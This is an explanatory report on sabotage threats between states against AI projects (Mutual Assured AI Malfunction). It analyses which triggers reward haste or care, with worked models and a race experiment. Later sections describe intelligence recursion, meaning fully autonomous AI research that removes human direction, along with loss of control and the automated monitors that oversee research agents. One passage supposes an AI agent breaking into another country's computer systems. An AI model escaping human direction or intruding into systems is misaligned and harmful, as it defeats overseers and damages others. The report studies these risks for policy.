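# Threats against AI projects that are conditional on unsafe conduct or refused inspection

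## Sabotage threats against AI projects and what can trigger them

A state that fears what a rival may build with artificial intelligence (AI) can threaten to sabotage the rival's work. Such threats became openly debated in 2025, when three American authors argued that the great powers would hold one another's most ambitious AI projects at risk, somewhat as nuclear powers hold one another's cities at risk. These threats are conditional, meaning that the state promises harm only if the target does, or fails to do, a stated thing. That act or failure is the trigger, and the choice of trigger largely determines which projects are most at risk.

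In a hypothetical case, two countries each have an AI project. The first project tests each system thoroughly before building the next, keeps people in charge of the research, and expects to reach superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in six years. The second skips most of the tests, hands as much of the research as it can to its own AI systems, and expects to reach superintelligence in three years. A third country then announces that it will sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Which project does this threat hurt more?

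If a state threatens to sabotage any AI project that nears completion, a careful project probably faces more risk than a careless one. It spends longer near completion, which gives saboteurs more time to find and attack it, and its managers can see that each month of testing prolongs the risk. If the state instead promised to attack only projects that hand their research over to machines, or only projects that turn inspectors away, the careless project would have more to fear, provided that the careful one could believe the promise to leave it alone.

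### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The debate began with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that rival states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

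In their account, states have two reasons to make the threat. The first is dominance, because a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons fast enough to overpower all others, and might even neutralize their nuclear arsenals. The second is loss of control, where the developers can no longer direct or stop their system, endangering other countries as well as their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, adds that even a state's allies would have good reason for alarm if that state risked losing control.

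The two fears call for different remedies. Careful work makes loss of control less likely, but it does nothing to calm a state that fears domination. It may alarm that state more, because a rival that can control its AI can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja openly accept the point about trust, giving the example that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

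"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A worried state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is doing. It can then move to covert sabotage that degrades the training of an AI system, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers. The top step is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state uses small interventions, on the lower steps, to show growing discomfort and a readiness to go further, so that the rival can change course before the damage becomes serious.

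All three authors presented this as a condition that states were already approaching by default, whether or not anybody wrote a doctrine. They argued that states have both the motive and the opportunity for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and that military cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. AI projects are also vulnerable. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories guard their information badly, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Project Rainier site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts at a fixed and known address.

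The authors recommend that states make this default less dangerous by explaining their escalation ladders to each other, holding talks on where the limits lie, avoiding fortifying data centers in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation, and developing ways to verify what each side is doing.

Critics have attacked both the description and the advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that mutual sabotage would produce stability. He and his co-author Oscar Delaney also question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and design their successors, could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. If small leads stay small, states have less reason to fear a rival's dominance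 and less reason to attack the rival to prevent it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also limited. Jason Ross Arnold observes, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that MAIM has no retaliatory strike at its core. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, in which the attacker moves before the danger matures. They count it as an advantage that such sabotage does not depend on anyone identifying the attacker. Under MAD, a state can more or less expect to be left in peace if it attacks nobody, but under MAIM a rival sabotages a project because of what it expects the project to become, even if the project has attacked nobody. The target therefore needs to know what would make the rival hold back.

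### What a coercive demand contains

Strategists' vocabulary for such situations comes mostly from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Biddle's *Coercion Theory* explains it for military officers. In coercion, the target can choose to comply or take the consequences, while in brute force the attacker takes or destroys what it wants regardless of what the target decides. The same act of sabotage can be either. A state that would wreck a rival's data center whatever the rival did is using brute force, and it gives no one a reason to work more safely.

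Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a target from starting something. Compellence is a threat meant to make the target do something, or stop something it has already begun. Both can work through punishment, where the coercer threatens to inflict pain, or through denial, where it threatens to make the effort fail. MAIM is mainly denial, since it is meant to convince a project's backers that their money and time won't produce a usable superintelligence. The threats at the top of the ladder, which extend to things other than AI, are closer to punishment.

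A red line is a limit, announced or merely understood, that brings a response when crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it need not be precise. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test the exact threshold. They concede that a line such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches human reasoning) means too little to shape what a rival expects.

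Every coercive demand needs an assurance as well as a threat. The coercer must promise, explicitly or implicitly, not to attack a target that complies. This assurance is easier to neglect than the threat, but Biddle argues that a target that suffers either way will not concede. Schelling also wrote that the victim "may have to be assured of what is not wanted."

Whether a threat against an AI project is deterrence or compellence depends mostly on timing. A threat against building a large AI project is deterrence if nobody has built one yet. The leading AI companies built theirs years ago, and most of them, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, plan for AI that conducts AI research. A demand that such a project halt, slow down or admit inspectors is much closer to compellence, because the project would have to change what it is already doing.

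That is bad news for the coercer, for reasons that Biddle sets out:

- A deterred state can save face, since it can always claim that it never meant to act. A state that shuts down a famous laboratory after a foreign threat submits in full view, and leaders resist that even when the coercer is stronger.
- Deterrence can last indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a deadline. With too little time the target cannot comply, and with too much it need not bother.
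- "We will not attack if you do not begin" describes the existing peace, so a target can believe it fairly easily. The coercer who wants a change has to say how much change, for how long, and why the pressure will end when it gets it.

Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which concludes that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Those studies concern ordinary disputes between states, so the figure may not apply to AI. It is still a reason not to assume that a project will comply just because the threatening state can hurt it.

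### Three triggers

The same state, with the same means of sabotage, could issue any of three quite different demands:

- Progress-based: "Stop before your systems come near superintelligence, or we will disable them." How carefully the project works makes no difference.
- Conduct-based: "You may go on improving your systems, but if you let them design their successors without people directing the work, we will disable them." The trigger is a dangerous way of developing AI, and capability as such does not set it off.
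- Verification-based: "Declare every training run above the agreed size and let our joint inspectors monitor it. If you refuse or obstruct them, we will disable your systems." The trigger is the refusal, even if the project has done nothing else wrong.

The terms of the last demand follow a hypothetical case that Daley constructs in *Proving the Negative* (2026) to test how the United States and China might check on each other. In his version, both states agree to take part and settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. This report adds the threat of sabotage to show what a verification-based threat would look like.

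The demands differ in how much a state keeps if it complies. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, object to MAIM that halting a program leaves its owner about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since the program is gone either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection and reply that threats can still be useful against a state determined to race, because they steer it toward less risky methods and force it to spend on protection. Both points have merit, but they apply to different triggers. The objection is hard to answer when the demand is to stop progress, because a state that will lose its project either way may prefer to gamble on finishing first. A state that changes its project's methods or admits inspectors may lose time, and inspection may expose secrets, but it keeps the project and so has a reason to comply that a state ordered to stop does not.

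The triggers also differ in whether they involve deterrence or compellence. An order to stop advancing is compellence for any project that is already advancing. A warning against fully autonomous research can remain deterrence as long as the project has not begun such research, and the target can comply quietly by not starting. A demand for inspection is compellence because the target must admit inspectors, and everyone will know who forced it to do so.

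"Superintelligence Strategy," the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM, does not separate the three triggers. It describes states threatening "destabilizing AI projects," a phrase that could cover a project because it is close to success, because it is reckless, or because outsiders cannot see into it. Its main red line is recursion, which concerns how a project works, but the paper singles it out partly because recursion is likely to lead quickly to dominance. The paper also treats the ability to sabotage as leverage a state could use to press its rival to accept inspection.

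The later defense contains the same mixture. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival will disrupt a superintelligence project whenever it sees an imminent threat. A careful project could be such a threat. Elsewhere they want states to tie sabotage to especially risky methods, which would spare a project that avoided them. They also say that a state that fortifies its project and dismisses demands for transparency confirms its hostile intentions, so others could justifiably consider "sober next steps."

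A government can hold all of these positions at once, but they give a project conflicting answers about how to avoid sabotage. Suppose a project keeps people in charge of its research and admits inspectors, but still comes within a year of superintelligence. It has met the standard on risky methods, yet it is the most urgent target under the standard of imminent threat. If its managers expect the rival to act on imminent threat, they have little reason to keep people in charge or admit inspectors.

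### Where matters stood in late 2026

No government is known to have adopted a doctrine of sabotaging AI projects under any of the three triggers, but individuals have proposed something like it. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote a document on how the United States should prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that his options range from sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack to missiles and bombs, a last resort that he calls the most dangerous option. The trigger is China's progress toward AGI, regardless of how carefully its projects are run.

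Attacks on data centers have already happened. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the Stargate venture's $30 billion data center in the Emirates but did not strike it. These events support the claim that data centers are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence for MAIM-style deterrence because Help Net Security reports no demand about how anyone should develop AI.

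Meanwhile, the leaders of the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence," or SI, as a name for AI in general.) Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the November date and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

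It is unclear what became of the promised dialogue round, and no public report of it taking place had appeared by 24 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of the dialogue as established in a speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) on 11 November, and said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after new American moves to restrict China's access to AI technology. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. VOA's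 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included that understanding.

Even a working incident channel would be modest. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects it to carry notices of events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a notice. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. A notice would tell a rival about an accident after it happened, but a threat against unsafe conduct would require the rival to be able to check how a laboratory works beforehand.

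Interest in restraint has still grown, including inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "pacing the frontier," a voluntary slowdown that would give regulators time to catch up. Kluth explains in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that rivals may keep racing anyway because each has to assume the other could cheat. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay published on 22 November that humanity could lose control of the technology. Trump has vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation," though he also reportedly said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi want regulations.

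The checks that could settle the worry about cheating are still only proposals. Daley assumes a shared interest in avoiding surprise to work out what monitoring would involve, but warns that verification cannot create that interest. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI, and the autumn's summits did not produce one. A state that wanted to punish a refusal of inspection in late 2026 would first have had to demand an inspection, because none had been agreed.

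## How the trigger changes the incentive to hurry

The argument that a progress-based threat rewards haste has four premises:

1. Careful development takes longer than careless development.
2. Each extra month under threat adds to the chance of an attack.
3. Finishing ends the danger, because a state with superintelligence can protect itself.
4. The threatening state treats careful and careless projects alike.

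If all four hold, a project's managers can reduce the risk of sabotage by taking less care.

### Why care costs more under threat

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Developers who test a system have to wait for the results, fix the problems they find and test again. Some people call this delay an "alignment tax," where alignment means making AI behave as people intend. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that analyses in American policy circles describe rigorous testing as a tax the United States cannot bear while it competes with China.

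However, the threat penalizes only the safety work that delays completion. Some safety work can run alongside other research, and a project would do some of it anyway, since a system that follows instructions is more useful than one that doesn't. Slowing AI development could also slow safety research, because researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes this among the arguments for racing.

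If the risk of attack is constant, a project that takes longer is less likely to finish. With a 5 percent chance of a disabling attack each month, a project has a 54 percent chance of getting through one year and a 29 percent chance of getting through two. But a progress-based threat applies only when a project is close to finishing, so spending an extra year on early systems, which are too weak to alarm anyone, doesn't add to the risk. The most important tests probably need the most advanced systems, so they would come late, when the threat does apply.

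The third premise appears in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. He argues that any side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the other side from attacking. That is a direct reason to hurry. But Mazarr also doubts that there is a finish line. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. If he is right, hurrying does not bring a project to a moment when it is suddenly safe. The project would still hurry if its managers believed in such a moment, and so might the rival deciding whether to attack.

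The fourth premise is true of a progress-based threat by definition. The threatening state can change this premise more easily than the others because it chooses the trigger.

A sabotage threat would add to the existing pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several formal models of AI competition. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources toward speed. Neither result depends on a threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would have little patience for tests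 even without a threat to their data centers.

### Whether stopping is any better than sabotage

A project can also stop, which is what the threatening state usually wants. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object to MAIM that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. The uncertainty of attacks strengthens this objection, because a state that halts is certain to lose its program, while a state that carries on may not be attacked or may survive the attack. If the two losses are equal, carrying on is the better choice however likely the attack is, and finishing quickly improves the odds.

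The losses may not be equal, though. A state that halts keeps its researchers, chips and less advanced systems, which have other uses. It also avoids the higher steps of the escalation ladder, and it loses much less by stopping if its rival stops too. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which China threatens American projects. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States would escalate.

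Hendrycks and Khoja claim that threats against a determined rival have two benefits, since they make the rival spend more on protection and push it toward safer methods. The cost of protection slows careful and careless projects alike, and a government short of money or time might cut its safety budget to cover it. Only the threat against risky methods gives a project a reason to be careful, because it is triggered by how the project is run.

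Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected a robust response. Delaney is less sure. He puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 percent, assuming that China feared American superintelligence enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. He says a threatened state might instead move its work to hardened underground sites, spread it over many locations, or race less visibly. A state that did any of these would be neither complying nor working more carefully.

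### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the choices fit together. It is the author's illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a government values safe completion of its project at 1, an accident at −1 and being stopped by an attack at 0. It can choose between two routes:

- The fast route takes 12 months and has a 30 percent risk of an accident at completion. Without a threat it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
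- The careful route takes 24 months and has a 10 percent risk. Without a threat it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Without a threat, the government takes the careful route. Suppose that a rival attacks at a constant rate of *h* per month, regardless of how the project is run, and that one attack ends the project. The project survives 12 months with probability exp(−12*h*) and 24 months with probability exp(−24*h*), so the fast route is worth 0.4 exp(−12*h*) and the careful route is worth 0.8 exp(−24*h*).

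The careful route starts out worth twice as much as the hasty one, but as *h* rises, its value falls twice as fast. The two routes are worth the same when exp(12*h*) = 2, which gives *h* = ln 2 / 12, or about 5.8 percent a month. Haste is the better choice only above that rate.

| Attack rate per month | Value of fast route | Value of careful route | Better route | Chance that the project causes an accident |
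|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.800 | Careful | 10.0% |
| 3% | 0.279 | 0.389 | Careful | 4.9% |
| 5% | 0.220 | 0.241 | Careful | 3.0% |
| 6% | 0.195 | 0.190 | Fast | 14.6% |
| 8% | 0.153 | 0.117 | Fast | 11.5% |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.073 | Fast | 9.0% |

The last column matters most to everyone outside the project. A weak threat reduces the chance of an accident, because it sometimes stops a project that would have had one. But once the attack rate passes 5.8 percent, the government switches routes and the chance of an accident jumps to about 15 percent, compared with 10 percent under no threat. It stays above 10 percent until the attack rate reaches about 9.2 percent.

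So far the government has had no reason to quit, because the example gives quitting no value. Rehman and colleagues describe roughly this situation, in which hurrying is always better than quitting, even under a very strong threat, if quitting is worth no more than being sabotaged. Suppose instead that quitting voluntarily is worth 0.1, perhaps because the government keeps its chips and stays at peace with the rival. The value of hurrying falls to 0.1 when the attack rate reaches 11.6 percent. The government therefore works carefully below 5.8 percent, hurries between 5.8 and 11.6 percent, and quits above that.

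If giving up is worth 0.2, there is no range in which the government hurries. Care and hurry are each worth exactly 0.2 at the rate where their values cross, so once care stops being the best way to continue, quitting is at least as good as continuing. Moderate threats can therefore be the worst, while strong threats may stop the project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to prevent an AI race and give researchers more time for safety work. This is compatible with the claim that threats reward haste, because the effect depends on how strong the threat is. A threat strong enough to stop the leading projects gives researchers more time, at least until better algorithms and hardware make large data centers unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this would eventually happen, so they expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. A weaker threat can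 leave the projects running and their managers in a hurry. A government deciding whether to issue a threat would need to know which effect it would have, but would probably have to guess, because that depends on how much its rival values what it would have to give up.

The exact thresholds matter little because they depend on the assumptions. If careful development took 18 months, it would remain the better choice up to 11.6 percent a month. If the government valued an accident at −2, care would be the better choice up to about 16 percent a month, and giving up would need to be worth only about 0.014 for haste never to be the best option. If sabotage delayed a project by a few months without ending it, the careful project would still suffer about twice as many setbacks as the hasty one, but each would do less harm.

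Competition, however, gives a project more reason to hurry. Suppose a rival has a 4 percent chance each month of finishing first, and second place is worth no more than being stopped. The longer the project takes, the more likely it is to be either beaten or attacked, so an attack rate of only 1.8 percent is enough to make hurrying worthwhile. If the rival's monthly chance is 5.8 percent, any progress-based threat will make the project better off hurrying. The threat is therefore most likely to backfire in a close race, which is also when states are most likely to make it.

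### Whether the fear of an accident would restrain a project

In the example, a government that fears accidents more is less willing to hurry. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a government is safe from accidents once its own project stops. A rival that is still racing might cause the same disaster.

Tan examines this situation in a model with two players, each of whom decides when to deploy a dangerous technology. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both players whoever causes it. When a player compares going first with going second, the harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so a bigger catastrophe gives neither player more reason to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which the players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

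Some models reach different results. Tan describes one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before a race has started and his are already in one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a third result, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. The theory leaves it unclear whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain real governments. That seems to depend largely on whether each government believes it can still affect what the other does.

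Tan's two remedies are relevant to sabotage threats, although he did not design them for that purpose. One is private liability, a loss that falls only on the player who deploys unsafely. A threat against unsafe conduct resembles this, provided the sabotage hits the unsafe project. The other remedy is sharing the prize, which makes second place worth having. A state would be doing something similar if it promised its rival a share of the benefits of AI or agreed to limit its own projects, and in the worked example that would raise the value of giving up.

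### How well the attacker must tell careful projects from careless ones

Suppose the threatening state attacks only when it believes a project is being careless. It will miss some careless projects and attack some careful ones by mistake. Let the detection rate, *d*, be the monthly rate at which it detects and attacks a careless project, and let the false-alarm rate, *f*, be the monthly rate at which it attacks a careful one.

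The analysis is easiest when both routes are equally attractive without a threat, which happens in the example when a rival has a 5.8 percent monthly chance of finishing first. The project then prefers the route on which it is more likely to escape attack. The chance of escape is exp(−24*f*) on the careful route and exp(−12*d*) on the fast one, so the project prefers the careful route only if the false-alarm rate *f* is less than half the detection rate *d*. The threshold is half because the careful project is exposed to mistakes for twice as long.

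With a detection rate of 10 percent a month, a careless project has a 30 percent chance of finishing its 12 months. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent a month, a careful project has the same chance of finishing its 24 months. So an attacker could be twice as likely to hit a careless project as a careful one in a given month and still give nobody a reason to be careful. If a careful project took three times as long as a careless one, the false-alarm rate would have to be below a third of the detection rate to give anyone that reason.

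When care already has an advantage, as in the original example, the attacker has more room for error. Care then pays as long as the false-alarm rate *f* is less than half the detection rate *d* plus about 2.9 percentage points. At a detection rate of 8 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 6.9 percent. If it were 2 percent, the careful route would be worth 0.495 and the fast route only 0.153. That difference is a much stronger reason for care than any progress-based threat in the table can provide, and the careful project still has a better-than-even chance of finishing.

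If the attacker cannot tell the two kinds of project apart, *f* equals *d* and the threat is again progress-based, however it is worded. A government might sincerely threaten to attack only reckless projects, but the threat would still reward recklessness if its intelligence agencies could see only how large and advanced each project was.

An attacker with poor intelligence can't solve this by attacking more often. If it acts on weaker evidence, it will hit more careless projects but also more careful ones, and false alarms will probably rise faster than detections. Waiting for strong evidence would spare most careful projects but miss many careless ones. This failure is less harmful, because a threat that is rarely carried out gives projects little incentive to be either more or less careful.

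Intelligence about rival projects will probably be poor. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Conduct is probably even harder to observe, because two data centers with the same chips and power use look alike from outside whether people or AI systems direct the research. Companies also keep their best systems to themselves for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, and finds that a longer delay makes breaking away from an agreed slow pace more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A careless project has a similar reason to hide, and each one that hides successfully lowers the detection rate.

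Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that enforceable agreements on safe AI development would give actors who care about safety a competitive advantage instead of a disadvantage, if breaking an agreement left an actor worse off than keeping it. A conduct-based threat would have the same effect if the attacker could decide what counts as unsafe and recognize it when it occurred. The project would also have to believe that its residual risk, the chance of being attacked despite having complied, was low.

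### An experiment with a simplified AI race

The calculations assume that decision-makers weigh risks coolly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave when speed and safety conflict. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

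Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

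The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk, measured by a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Participants in a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose it 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference.

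This result bears on conduct-based threats, though the researchers did not present it that way. The setback worked somewhat like a penalty with no false alarms, since a participant who always chose Safe ran no risk of it. Raising the maximum penalty from 10 to 60 percent reduced unsafe choices by only about eight percentage points, and raising it further had no detectable effect. Even a penalty that falls only on unsafe conduct may therefore change behavior less than one would expect from calculating the payoffs, at least when a rival is gaining ground by acting unsafely.

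The rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. In the statistical models, a participant who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65 to 70 percent chance after the rival chose it. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the model that supports it best, being one full step further behind would raise an even chance to about 57 percent. That estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048). In a similar model that left out the participant's first move, it was not significant (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

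If the effect of lagging is real, it weakens the claim that sabotage usefully slows a determined rival, because a rival that sabotage has put behind may take more risks to catch up. The strong response to the other player's last move is more encouraging, because it suggests that safe behavior can spread as well as unsafe behavior. However, both findings came from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they are associations and do not establish what caused the choices.

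A laboratory game can show that ordinary people who are not especially fond of risk will still choose unsafe development when a rival gains by it, but not how often a government would. The participants were individuals who played for about 20 minutes and for at most a few pounds, whereas a government has advisers, intelligence agencies and years to deliberate, and may think its survival is at stake. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, while a serious AI accident could hurt everyone.

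The game also leaves out the main element of the argument about threats, since no player could attack another. The race ended at random, so moving faster did not get a player out of danger any sooner. A closer test would add a third player who could halt either company, let each company end its exposure to attack by reaching a finish line, and vary how well the third player could see whether each company was choosing Safe.

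## Threats triggered by unsafe conduct

A threat can favor careful projects only if the threatening state can specify what counts as careless. Intelligence recursion is the risky method that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to discourage. If a recursion is much more likely to be sabotaged than research directed by people, even a determined rival may choose to keep people in charge.

The threat then penalizes one method, recursion, and the penalty has to be large because recursion is so fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a recursion that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A government will give up that speed only if it believes that a recursion would probably be discovered and stopped.

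### What an intelligence recursion is

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development," as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. In their example, one AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its owner runs 10,000 copies, which together design the next generation of systems, and that generation designs the one after it.

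In a recursion, people no longer choose the problems, judge the results or decide what to build. In AI-assisted research they still do, even if AI writes nearly all of the code and runs most of the experiments. A project could therefore use an enormous amount of AI without starting a recursion.

Hendrycks and colleagues single out this method because the first generation's safeguards also have to hold for its successors, and current safeguards are not very reliable even for current systems. They add that developers usually learn by trial and error, but can't test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking the disaster they are testing for. The three authors would expect a full-speed recursion with the best existing safeguards to lead to a loss of control by default.

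A recursion could also make a small lead decisive, so a defender of the proposal, replying below Wildeford's article, argues that attempting one is a "bid for dominance" in a way that other AI development might not be. This makes recursion an unusually convenient red line, because states that fear an accident and states that fear being dominated can both object to it without agreeing on which danger is worse.

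### How close companies were to a recursion in 2026

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its research its own AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates," doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads," completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

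Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work the company measured had reached AL5, where an AI system finds a problem, decides how to address it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Anthropic had not begun a recursion as "Superintelligence Strategy" defines the term.

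These figures warrant some caution. Anthropic built the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that AI systems may end up grading the work of AI systems. The 26 percent is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

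Even so, the figures show how a project could approach the red line without visibly crossing it. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times the number of copies in the 2025 illustration, though the agents were far less capable. The remaining difference is human supervision, which can decrease gradually, so a rival would struggle to say how little of it counts as none. An automated monitor checks every action the agents take, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week from that system reach a person. Employees also supervise the agents they use, so these cases aren't the only human oversight.

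Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce supervision. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. When people are the slowest part of the process, reducing their role speeds up the rest of the work.

A recursion matters to rivals mostly because it might feed on itself, and researchers have begun to estimate how near that is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They measure capability in points on an index that combines many benchmark results. The loop works roughly like this:

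1. Researchers make AI algorithms 1 percent more efficient, which raises the capability of the resulting systems by about 0.065 points.
2. The more capable systems make research more productive. If each point adds 15 percent, then 0.065 points adds about 1 percent.
3. The extra research makes the algorithms about 1 percent more efficient again, and the gain has reproduced itself.

If each point of model improvement raises productivity by more than 15 percent, each round of gains is larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at around 9 percent per point, at which a 1 percent gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 percent and the effect dies away. They calculated this by spreading the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since February 2025. The engineers probably overestimated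 their increase, so the true figure would be lower. However, the researchers think the figure is rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They also lack important data that only the companies hold, such as how much computing power goes to AI systems doing research.

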